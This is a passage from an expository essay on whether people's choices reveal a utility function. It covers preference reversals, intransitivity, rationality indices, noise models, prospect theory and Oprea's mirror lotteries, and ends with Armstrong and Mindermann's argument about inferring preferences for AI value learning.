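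Many economists doubted that preference reversals mattered for economics. David Grether and Charles Plott ran the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the reversals persisted when they varied the design, including when they used real payments. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, which they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Reversals were less frequent, though, when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, and Collins and James (2015) note that James Cox and Grether managed to reduce them in 1996. Collins and James attribute reversals to random choice as well as the way people are asked.

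We can't tell from a reversal alone whether the choice or the price was wrong, but here there is some reason to suspect the prices. In the first experiment, students asked an average of $3.56 more than the average payout for the long shots and 7 cents less for the safe bets. Someone who loves risk might value a long shot that highly, but then they should also choose it. If they ask a lot because they forgot to allow for the odds, the price probably doesn't express what they want. This argument relies on evidence about how people arrive at their prices, as well as on the conflict between their answers.

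Even a poor method of pricing bets could be sensible to use. Lichtenstein and Slovic report the psychologist Amos Tversky's view that we can't call people irrational until we have compared the losses from their errors with the effort of thinking harder. A rough method may save a lot of effort and do nearly as well as a careful one, as long as nobody has designed the bets to exploit it.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

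Tversky had tried to produce a more basic kind of inconsistency in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed each chance of winning as the shaded part of a circle, so that the odds of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. He expected people to ignore such small differences and choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, because the first gamble in each pair had the bigger prize. But the difference in odds between A and E is easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose E over A. No utility function fits all five choices, since A's utility would have to be both higher and lower than E's.

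Tversky screened 18 students and kept eight who seemed prone to this pattern. He gave each of them every pair 20 times over several weeks. Most of the eight tended to choose in a circle, as he had predicted. The experiment seemed to show that such people exist, but because of the screening, we can't use it to estimate how common they are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Tversky's students didn't make the same choice every time, so he had looked at which gamble each of them chose more often. A majority of choices can go round in a circle even if the person's preferences never do. Suppose someone's taste in three gambles varies from day to day, and they are equally likely to have any of these rankings, best first:

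- X, Y, Z
- Y, Z, X
- Z, X, Y

Each of the three rankings is transitive, but X is above Y in two of them, Y is above Z in two, and Z is above X in two. Over many days, the person will choose X over Y about two-thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X.

Shifting preferences can't explain every circle of choices. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in the circle, so their frequencies can't add up to more than 2, however the person's rankings vary. Shifting but transitive preferences could therefore explain someone making each choice 60% of the time, which gives a total of 1.8, but not 90% of the time, which gives 2.7. Regenwetter and colleagues used conditions like this one to re-examine Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that the results of many studies designed to produce intransitive choices are consistent with transitive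 preferences.

This makes the evidence for circular preferences much weaker than the evidence for the mug, snack and betting effects. But a person whose ranking changes from day to day still doesn't have a single utility function. Each ranking needs a different function, and we would have to ask which of these functions, if any, the person is bad at maximising.

Suppose instead that someone really does have circular preferences. Reversing any one of the five choices would break the circle, so we can't tell from transitivity alone which choice is wrong. If we think people should care about the average payout, we can say that choosing E over A is right and the other four choices are wrong, but then we are ranking the gambles by our own standard, as we did with the energy tariffs.

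### How much money does inconsistency waste?

All these experiments can show that someone's choices don't fit any single utility function. It would also help to know how badly they fail to fit, and the economist Sydney Afriat proposed a way to measure this for choices that involve prices and budgets.

Suppose Dora has $10 a week to spend on fruit. In the first week, a bag of pears costs $1 and a bag of plums costs $2, and she buys two bags of pears and four of plums. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys four bags of pears and two of plums. She spends the full $10 each week, though she could have bought the other week's fruit for $8. Her first choice implies that she prefers the basket with more plums, and her second implies that she prefers the one with more pears. No utility function fits both choices if she always prefers more fruit to less. Afriat proved that if a set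 of purchases contains no contradictions of this sort, including cycles of three or more purchases, then some utility function fits them all.

We can measure how serious a contradiction is by inferring less from each purchase. At first we assumed that Dora liked what she bought at least as much as anything else she could have had for $10. Suppose we assume only that she liked it at least as much as anything she could have had for $9, or 90% of her budget. The contradiction remains, because the other basket cost only $8. At 80% it disappears, because she could be indifferent between the two baskets. Afriat's efficiency index is the highest percentage at which no contradictions remain, written as a number between 0 and 1. Dora's index is 0.8, so we can say that she chose as if she were willing to waste up to a fifth of her budget.

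The index doesn't show in which week she wasted the money. If she prefers the basket with more plums, she should have bought it in the second week too, when it was cheaper. If she prefers the one with more pears, her mistake was in the first week.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv, Müller and colleagues, 2014) applied the index to 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out, with equal odds for each, and the cost of putting money in each account varied from choice to choice. The average index was 0.88, so people chose on average as if they were willing to waste about 12% of their budgets. Scores tended to be higher among men, younger people, and people with more education or higher incomes. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more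 household wealth, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as income and education.

The link with wealth suggests that the index partly reflects how well people make decisions outside the laboratory. But a high score doesn't mean that someone is choosing well. A person who puts everything in the first account every time would score a perfect 1, because their choices fit a utility function that depends only on that account. Yet whenever the second account is cheaper, putting everything there would give them the same 50% chance of a bigger prize. If all they want is money, they are making a mistake that doesn't lower their score.

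A high score also doesn't mean that someone maximises expected utility. Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito developed a separate measure of distance from expected utility in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2023), and applied it to three large experiments of this kind. Many participants' choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility.

### Counting swaps

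Afriat's index requires prices. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester's *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015) proposes the swaps index, which works with any list of choices. For a given ranking of the options, we count how many of the available options rank above the one the person picked in each choice. We would have to swap that many options past the chosen one to make it the best available. We then add up the swaps over all the choices. The swaps index is the lowest total that any ranking gives, usually expressed as an average per observation.

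Suppose someone picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z}, and x from {x, y, z}. There are only six strict rankings of x, y and z, so we can check them all.

| Ranking, best first | x from {x, y} | y from {y, z} | z from {x, z} | x from {x, y, z} | Total swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x, z, y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| y, x, z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| y, z, x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
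| z, x, y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| z, y, x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The ranking x, y, z needs only one swap in four observations, so the index is 0.25. Unlike Afriat's index, this one seems to identify a particular choice, picking z over x, as the odd one out. It also makes precise one version of Lara Buchak's idea that we should look for the consistent preferences closest to a person's actual ones.

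But the nearest ranking can depend on which menus we offer and how often. If we leave out the choice from all three options, the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y tie at one swap each. If we keep that choice but offer the one between x and z three times, and the person picks z every time, x, y, z needs three swaps and z, x, y needs only two, so z, x, y becomes the nearest. We would then infer a different preference, even though the person chose the same option from each menu as before.

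The same thing happens with the snacks. Someone who asked for an apple a week ahead and later took a Mars bar made one choice each way, so ranking apples first fits their choices no better than ranking Mars bars first. If the researchers had asked about next week's snack on three separate days, and the person had chosen an apple each time, ranking apples first would have fit better. But asking the same question more often can hardly settle whether the person really prefers apples.

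Apesteguia and Ballester show that, with enough data, the nearest ranking will match a person's true preferences under a range of models in which people choose better options more often than worse ones. That assumption is reasonable if errors are like Ana's occasional coffee, but much less so if they all go the same way. If the cafeteria always puts the fruit at the front, Joe will always take fruit, and the nearest ranking will put fruit above cake, whichever he would rather eat. Even the man who always takes the holiday he will enjoy least has a perfect swaps index of zero.

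## Can one utility function plus errors explain those choices?

An error model describes how someone's choices differ from those that would maximise their utility function. We can add one to fit a single utility function to choices that no utility function fits on its own. But if we can assume any errors we like, we can fit any utility function to any choices, so it makes sense to start with a weak error model and strengthen it only when it fails.

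### Slips and near-ties

In the weakest model, which we used for Ana's tea and coffee, she picks the better option except for a fixed share of random slips. This makes all mistakes equally likely, so she would give up the piano for the umbrella as often as she picked the worse of two nearly identical teas, which is hard to believe.

Under the logit rule, an option's chance of being the one she picks rises with its utility. For two options, A and B, the chance of choosing A is

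P(A) = exp(α u(A)) / [exp(α u(A)) + exp(α u(B))],

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The odds of choosing A over B are then exp(α[u(A) − u(B)]) to 1, so they depend only on α and the difference between the two utilities. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this rule in a program that infers people's preferences from their choices. They call α a noise parameter, but a higher α means less noise, so "precision" is a better name. If α is zero, the person chooses at random, and if it is infinite, they always choose the best option.

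Ana's utilities were 1 for the piano, 0.6 for the bicycle and 0 for the umbrella. Her mixed lottery had an expected utility of 0.68.

| Precision (α) | Chance of choosing the lottery over the bicycle | Chance of choosing the piano over the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% |
| 10 | 69% | 99.995% |
| 50 | 98% | almost 100% |

At a precision of 10, Ana makes the wrong choice between the lottery and the bicycle about three times in ten, but takes the umbrella over the piano only about once in 22,000 choices. These values of α are for utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If we multiplied all her utilities by 50, we would have to divide α by 50 to describe the same behaviour.

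A logit chooser takes the better of two options more than half the time, as long as her precision is above zero. Noise can push her choices towards an even split, but it can't make her choose the worse option more often.

This already makes the mug experiment hard to explain. If being a seller affected neither the students' tastes nor their precision, about the same share of sellers and choosers should have chosen the mug over $5. But most sellers kept the mug, while most choosers took the money.

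### Dividing the odds by four

We can test this more exactly with two problems from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). In the first, 80% of people chose 3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, which divides both chances of winning by four, only 35% chose a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000. Psychologists call this shift away from the safer option the common-ratio effect. Like Ben's Allais preferences, it violates the independence axiom.

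Set the utility of winning nothing at 0, and write D for the advantage of the certain sum in the first problem:

D = u(3,000) − 0.8 u(4,000).

In the second problem, the advantage of the safer option is

0.25 u(3,000) − 0.2 u(4,000) = D/4.

Now suppose everyone has the same utility function and follows the logit rule with the same precision. If 80% choose the certain sum, the odds are 4 to 1, so

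exp(αD) = 4, and αD = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

In the second problem, αD/4 ≈ 0.347, so the odds of choosing the safer option are exp(0.347) ≈ 1.41 to 1. The share choosing it should then be 1.41/2.41, or about 59%.

So noise alone should lower the share from 80% to 59%, but Kahneman and Tversky found 35%. We can't get closer to 35% by adjusting α or the utilities, because the first problem fixes αD. Since D is positive, dividing it by a larger number would bring the share closer to 50% but not below it. If people instead make mistakes at a fixed rate, the share should stay at 80%.

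People have different tastes. Suppose 12% always take the riskier option and the other 88% take the certain sum 91% of the time, which again makes 80% overall. In the second problem, the 88% should choose the safer option about 64% of the time, which makes 56% overall. No mixture of logit choosers produces an appreciably lower share.

We can get down to 40% if we drop the logit rule and assume only that people choose the better option at least half the time, and aren't more accurate when the difference between the options is smaller. This requires a fifth of people to always take the riskier option, and the rest to always take the certain sum in the first problem and toss a coin in the second. The result isn't far from 35%, but most people would have to be perfectly reliable in one problem and no better than chance in the other.

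A fall from 80% to 59% would look like a common-ratio effect even though nobody's underlying preferences violated independence. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) argues that we can therefore infer little about people's preferences from earlier experiments without strong assumptions about noise. Noise can also produce the reverse effect. If only 20% of people chose the certain sum in the first problem, the logit rule would imply that 41% choose the safer option in the second.

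*How common is the common-ratio effect?* re-examines 143 versions of the experiment. The usual effect appeared in 59.4% of them, no effect in 30.1% and the reverse effect in 10.5%. Noise could produce a mixture like this if experimenters mostly chose problems in which the certain sum was popular.

McGranaghan and colleagues proposed asking people for valuations instead of choices. Each person states the amount of money that would make two options equally attractive, once for the original problem and once for the scaled-down one. Noise scatters the answers, but if it raises them as often as it lowers them, the median answer should be the same for both problems. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no evidence of a systematic preference that would produce the common-ratio effect.

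Economists still disagree about this. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) argues that valuation tests are themselves biased when people choose with some randomness. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports new departures from expected utility that no prominent model explains. Noise probably accounts for part of what experimenters have called the common-ratio effect, but it is a poor explanation for a swing from 80% to 35%.

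### Weighting the odds

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation was prospect theory, in which people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. They tend to give small chances more weight than they should, and large chances less. They also value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and losses count for more than gains of the same size.

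Suppose Eva gives a certain outcome a weight of 1, an 80% chance a weight of 0.6, a 25% chance 0.29 and a 20% chance 0.26. Suppose also, for simplicity, that she values money in proportion to the amount. In the first problem, the certain sum scores 3,000 and the gamble scores 0.6 × 4,000 = 2,400. In the second, the safer option scores 0.29 × 3,000 = 870 and the riskier one scores 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040. She therefore chooses the certain sum in the first problem and the riskier option in the second, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants did.

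With weights like these, people will pay too much for a small chance of a gain or to avoid a small chance of a loss, and too little when the chance is large. So they take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, but avoid them when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman called this the "fourfold pattern".

Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, explains why people turn down small bets. The forum post *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* imagines Neville, who refuses a coin toss to win $55 or lose $50 unless he has at least $20,000. The traditional explanation is that each extra dollar is worth a little less to him than the last. The post uses an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin to show what this explanation would imply.

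If Neville refuses the bet, the $55 he could win is worth no more to him than the $50 he could lose. The last dollar he could win is then worth at most 10/11 as much as the last dollar he could lose. These two dollars are $105 apart, and he would refuse the bet at any wealth below $20,000, so the value of a dollar falls by at least an eleventh with every $105 he gains. At $20,000, an extra dollar is worth only about 1% of what it was worth at $15,000. With $15,000, he would therefore refuse a coin toss to win $150,000 or lose $1,500, which is absurd.

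If losses count double, Neville still refuses the small bet, because losing $50 is as bad as failing to win $100, but he accepts the large one. One commenter on the post suggested instead that Neville might reasonably suspect anyone who offers him a favourable bet. Another doubted that he would still refuse if someone described the bet as an even chance of ending up with $14,950 or $15,055.

This last comment raises the question of whether loss aversion is part of what Neville wants. We could say that he really minds losses more than he enjoys gains, in which case he is right to refuse. Or we could say that he wants money, and that thinking in terms of gains and losses distorts his judgement. We can read decision weights in the same two ways, as a taste for certainty or as a distorted sense of the odds.

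Kahneman and Tversky leaned towards seeing departures from expected utility as distortions. *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) quotes their warning that such departures "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker and others have used prospect theory to remove these distortions from people's answers. In the mug experiment, though, Kahneman and his colleagues thought the sellers really did want the mugs more.

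### Wanting it now

Hyperbolic discounting is a similar model for choices over time. A person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days and k measures impatience. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If k is 1, tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55, so they take the $100. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so they plan to wait for the $110, but change their mind and take the $100 when the 30th day comes.

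Setting k at 1 makes this person very impatient, but any k above 0.1 produces the same change of mind. Someone who took the same percentage off for each day of delay would never switch, because delaying both rewards by 30 days would shrink their values in the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting could also help explain why people in Amsterdam asked for an apple and then took a Mars bar, if they were weighing immediate pleasure against later health benefits.

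If we mistake a bias like this for random noise, we may infer the wrong preferences. Evans and colleagues give the example of people who smoke every day while wishing they could quit. If we assume that people make only random errors, we have to conclude that these people want to smoke, because random errors wouldn't happen every day. In one of their simulations, a character eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A program that assumes only random errors infers that she prefers doughnuts. When the researchers allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because it could attribute the doughnuts to temptation.

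### The best a noisy chooser can do

Someone who wants only money and makes the best possible use of an imprecise brain can also behave as prospect theory predicts. For example, a person pricing lotteries with a $25 prize might know that the lotteries are worth $12.50 on average, but have only a rough impression of what each one is worth. If these impressions are off by about as much as the lotteries differ from one another, the person's best estimate of a lottery's value is halfway between their impression of it and $12.50.

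On average, this person will price a 10% chance of $25 at $7.50, though its average payout is $2.50, and a 90% chance at $17.50, though its average payout is $22.50. So they overprice long shots and underprice near-certainties. Yet trusting their first impressions would double their average squared error.

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) lists several models of this kind. In one of them, people do nothing about the noise in their valuations except avoid naming a price outside the range of possible prizes. This is enough to produce the fourfold pattern, because an error at the bottom of the range can only be upwards and an error at the top can only be downwards.

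If models like these are right, people can have a utility function and systematically fail to maximise it, though they do badly only compared with someone who can calculate perfectly.

### Lotteries with the risk taken out

The economist Ryan Oprea tested whether the fourfold pattern and loss aversion have anything to do with risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the participant receives the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant receives the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Participants put a value on each version by choosing between the boxes and a series of sure amounts.

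Risk preferences can't explain valuing the mirror at less than $22.50, because the mirror has no risk. But the 184 participants in the main experiment made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. They overvalued sets with a few winning boxes and undervalued sets with many. With losses, they treated sets with a few losing boxes as worse than they were, and sets with many as better. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

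Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. Someone who weights losses one and a half times as much as gains will turn down a mirror with 50 boxes of $14 and 50 boxes of minus $10, even though it pays $2 for certain.

People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from average payouts in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. The pattern was stronger in people who decided quickly or gave inconsistent answers when they saw the same problem twice. It hardly changed when Oprea used four boxes instead of 100, so difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to have caused it. When the experiment was run with students, more training and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

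Oprea concluded that the classic patterns are largely mistakes that people make when something is hard to value. People may still have real feelings about risk, but he argued that the prices they put on lotteries are unlikely to reveal them reliably.

### Did the participants understand the boxes?

In a comment with the same title as Oprea's paper, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue that Oprea's results arose because the experiment confused participants. Three-quarters of them got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid, but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount,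 compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

Careless answers could also look like the fourfold pattern. If someone picks a price at random between $0 and $25, the price will usually be too high for a set worth $2.50 and too low for a set worth $22.50. The limited-precision models predict similar errors, but they assume that people are making the best of a rough impression, not that they have stopped paying attention.

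In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) replies that the questions were there to train participants, who made fewer mistakes as they went along. He also finds that the average valuation of mirrors follows the fourfold pattern even among participants who made no mistakes on the questions. About three-quarters of this group's valuation errors went in the direction that prospect theory predicts. In *“Complexity” 2*, Simonsohn (2025) defends using the median, arguing that a few extreme answers can move an average a long way. For the mirror worth $2.50, only 3% of the participants who had made no mistakes on the questions gave values close to the average.

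These two descriptions are compatible. The typical participant who understood the questions got the mirrors right, while a minority got them wrong, mostly in the direction Oprea expected. The disagreement is about whether this minority used poor rules of thumb or were still confused. Oprea relies on the correlation between people's errors in mirrors and lotteries, which remains strong among those who made no mistakes in training. But carelessness could also produce a correlation, as Banki and colleagues argue in a revised version of their comment, because careless people would price both kinds of boxes too close to the middle.

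Asking people to choose between two options is a better test, because random answers then produce an even split instead of a fourfold pattern. George Wu, one of the critics, ran such an experiment. People took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. But Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people's choices between mirrors were almost the same as their choices between lotteries.

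Wakker accepts that people can show the same patterns when there is no risk, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory partly on how people perceive things like brightness and temperature, so they never expected the patterns to appear only in gambles. Wakker also objects that Oprea uses "preference" to mean a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, when economists usually mean whatever ranking the person's choices reveal. Under the usual definition, a risk preference can be irrational.

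The mirrors are useful because we don't have to infer the utility function from the choices. If we assume only that participants want more money, anyone who passes up $22.50 for $18 has made a mistake. But if they did so because they misunderstood the rules, we learn little about how they choose outside the laboratory.

Mistakes are harder to identify in lottery choices, because a participant who prices the mirrors correctly but still undervalues a 90% chance of $25 may dislike risk. But Oprea points to evidence that risk makes problems harder. In an experiment by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, people overbid for objects of uncertain value, and the rate of overbidding was 20 percentage points lower when the researchers removed the uncertainty. So someone could price every mirror correctly and still make mistakes with lotteries.

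### One equation, two people

If Eva wants as much money as possible on average, and her weights are a distorted sense of the odds, we can say which of her choices is a mistake, which we couldn't do for Ben. Her mistake is in the first problem, where she takes 3,000 over a gamble worth 3,200 on average. In the second problem, she correctly takes the gamble worth 800 on average over the one worth 750.

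But this depends on the utility function we assume she has. Suppose 3,000 is worth 85% as much to her as 4,000, because she has less use for the last thousand. With the same weights, she still makes the same two choices. The certain sum is now better in the first problem, with an expected utility of 0.85 against 0.8. Her mistake is in the second, where she takes an option with an expected utility of 0.2 over the safer one, which has 0.2125.

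Now suppose Felix makes the same choices as Eva in every gamble we offer. He understands the odds, but he hates to miss out on a prize that was nearly his, so an 80% chance is worth much less to him than 80% of the prize. The same equation, with the same weights and values for money, describes both of them. The weights describe an error that Eva makes, and we can calculate how much she loses by it. But they also describe what Felix cares about, so he loses nothing he wants by choosing as he does.

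If the equation correctly predicts their choices in gambles that we didn't use to estimate it, we have learned that their choices follow a stable pattern. We couldn't have learned that from the trivial utility function of ones and zeros. We may also have good reason to prefer the equation to a simpler one with only random noise. But however well it fits, we can't use it to tell whether we are looking at Eva or Felix. More gambles would give us better estimates of the weights, but Eva and Felix would make the same choices in those gambles too.

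## If errors are allowed, can choices show which utility function a person has?

Eva and Felix make the same choices for different reasons, but we assumed that both of them like money. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choices can't establish even that. If we put no limits on the mistakes a person might make, whatever they do is compatible with their wanting anything. The researchers asked the question because engineers hope to build AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

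### Reward functions and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The reward function, which serves as the utility function here, gives each act in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner is the rule, including any biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Eva's distorted sense of the odds is part of her planner, while Felix's hatred of near misses is part of his reward function. An explanation fits if its planner and reward function together produce the person's behaviour.

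Suppose Gus has soup instead of salad for lunch, and walks home instead of taking the bus. Here are three explanations that fit.

| | Soup | Salad | Walk | Bus | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent Gus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Pick the highest number |
| Perverse Gus | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Pick the lowest number |
| Indifferent Gus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always have soup and walk |

Suppose Gus has soup and walks. Competent Gus wants both, and his reward function gives 1 to what he chooses and 0 to everything else. Perverse Gus would rather have salad and take the bus, but always does the opposite of what he wants. Indifferent Gus doesn't care either way and follows a fixed rule that leads to the same choices.

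We can also mix these. Perhaps Gus wants soup and the bus, and his planner picks the option with the highest number at lunch and the lowest after work. We can even pair any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces soup and a walk. Such a pair always fits what Gus does, and that is enough for Armstrong and Mindermann to prove that behaviour puts no restriction on the reward function.

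Watching Gus for longer doesn't help. Suppose we offer him $5 to take the bus, and he accepts. Competent Gus wanted the money more than the walk. Perverse Gus hates being paid to take the bus even more than he hates walking. Indifferent Gus follows a rule that includes accepting the offer. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know in advance what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. Asking Gus what he wants doesn't help either, because his answer is another act, and perverse Gus might say the opposite of what he would like to say.

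The planners do differ in what Gus would do if his wants changed. If he stopped wanting soup, competent Gus would switch to salad, while indifferent Gus would behave as before. But to run this test, we would need to know that his wants had changed, and we were hoping to learn about his wants from his behaviour.

### How badly could a helper do?

Suppose a friend orders lunch for Gus. She knows everything about how he behaves but assumes nothing about his planner, so for all she knows, each dish could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. Her regret is the value to Gus of the better dish minus the value of the one she orders. It can be as high as 2, if she orders a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1.

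If she always orders soup, her regret could be 2. If she tosses a coin, her expected regret is at most 1, half the maximum, and no other way of choosing guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann take a more general version of this bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied observers that see only a corrupted version of the rewards. Whatever the helper does, her regret is at least half of the largest possible regret for some reward function.

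This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't depend on how likely Gus is to be perverse. Nearly everyone would order him the soup, but they would be relying on an assumption about how people choose that they couldn't have learned just by watching Gus.

### Why not pick the simplest explanation?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. It seems simpler to say that Gus likes soup than that he hates it and always gets it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity doesn't help us work out which utility function a person has.

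They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program for everything Gus would do in every situation is a million characters long. If an explanation fits his behaviour, we can turn it into a program for that behaviour by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If this instruction takes 100 characters, no explanation that fits can be shorter than 999,900 characters, because otherwise we could write a program for his behaviour in fewer than a million characters.

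We can also start from the program for his behaviour and build any of the three explanations in the table by adding a few lines, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest". If the extra lines take 100 characters, each of the three explanations is at most 1,000,100 characters long. So even the simplest possible explanation of Gus is at most 200 characters shorter than any of these three.

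We can also reverse the most sensible explanation of Gus by putting a minus sign in front of every number in the reward function and having the planner reverse the signs before it starts. The program is barely longer and produces the same behaviour, but under this explanation Gus wants the opposite of everything we thought he wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that any explanation we would find sensible is much longer than the three in the table, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which choices in the Allais gambles were rational, they got different answers.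 These examples don't prove the claim about length, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. But if it is false, the sensible explanation only ties with the others, so we still can't use simplicity to pick it out.

It is less clear how close the tie is. Theorists usually convert program lengths into probabilities by halving the probability for every extra bit, so an explanation that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. A small difference in length could therefore make one explanation much more likely than the other, but which one is shorter can depend on the programming language. Competent Gus has the shorter program if the language has a command for picking the highest number but not the lowest, and perverse Gus does if it has only a command for picking the lowest. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we could invent a language in which the correct explanation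 is the single character 0. They limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like reversing signs take little code, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, so they describe their results as semi-formal.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time makes little difference, because indifferent Gus's rule takes no longer to run than his behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because one of the two is already trivial in each of the three explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it allows mixtures in which Gus follows a fixed rule for part of his life and competently pursues ones and zeros for the rest.

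This problem differs from ordinary scepticism because competent Gus and perverse Gus will always behave the same way. In an interview with Daniel Filan, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says that we have to rely on some idea of a simple or reasonable explanation anyway, because otherwise we couldn't rule out an invisible god who will turn off the sun tomorrow. But the theory about the god makes a different prediction from ordinary astronomy, so we can test it by waiting until tomorrow.

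People work out what their friends want and often agree about it, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they can't have learned from behaviour alone. They call these "normative assumptions", because they concern what it is reasonable to want and to do. One example is the principle of charity, by which we interpret other people as mostly reasonable. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give more specific examples, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, or that a person's moral values matter more than their tastes. Most people would call the first common sense, while the second is a judgement about which of a person's preferences should take priority.

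### Assuming particular biases

One approach is to guess which biases people have. Evans and colleagues did this in their program, which allowed for false beliefs and temptation. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that their doughnut eater preferred the vegetarian café. To check whether this estimate was sensible, the researchers showed her three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them also thought she did.

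The 54% has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so we can't be confident that most people would agree. But if people had assumed that she liked best what she chose most often, nearly all would have said doughnuts. The 54% is also a share of the judges, while the program's 0.59 is its degree of confidence.

In another experiment, the judges first saw evidence that a character preferred the café. On her way there, she passed a doughnut shop and went into it. The judges rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Another group saw a similar trip without the evidence of her preference and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that she liked that particular shop, or didn't know that a nearer one was open. The program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

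So the program makes some of the same assumptions that people make about each other. This doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, because the character was invented and had no real preference to discover. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human judgement.

We can also easily assume the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing a lot of sleep. The natural explanation is that he underestimated the work. If we assume instead that he gives too much weight to immediate rewards, we might infer that he enjoys writing all night.

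### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid guessing. They simulated characters moving around small grids in which some squares carried rewards and others penalties. Some characters planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and every type also had a noisy version. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the characters planned, and searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce their behaviour.

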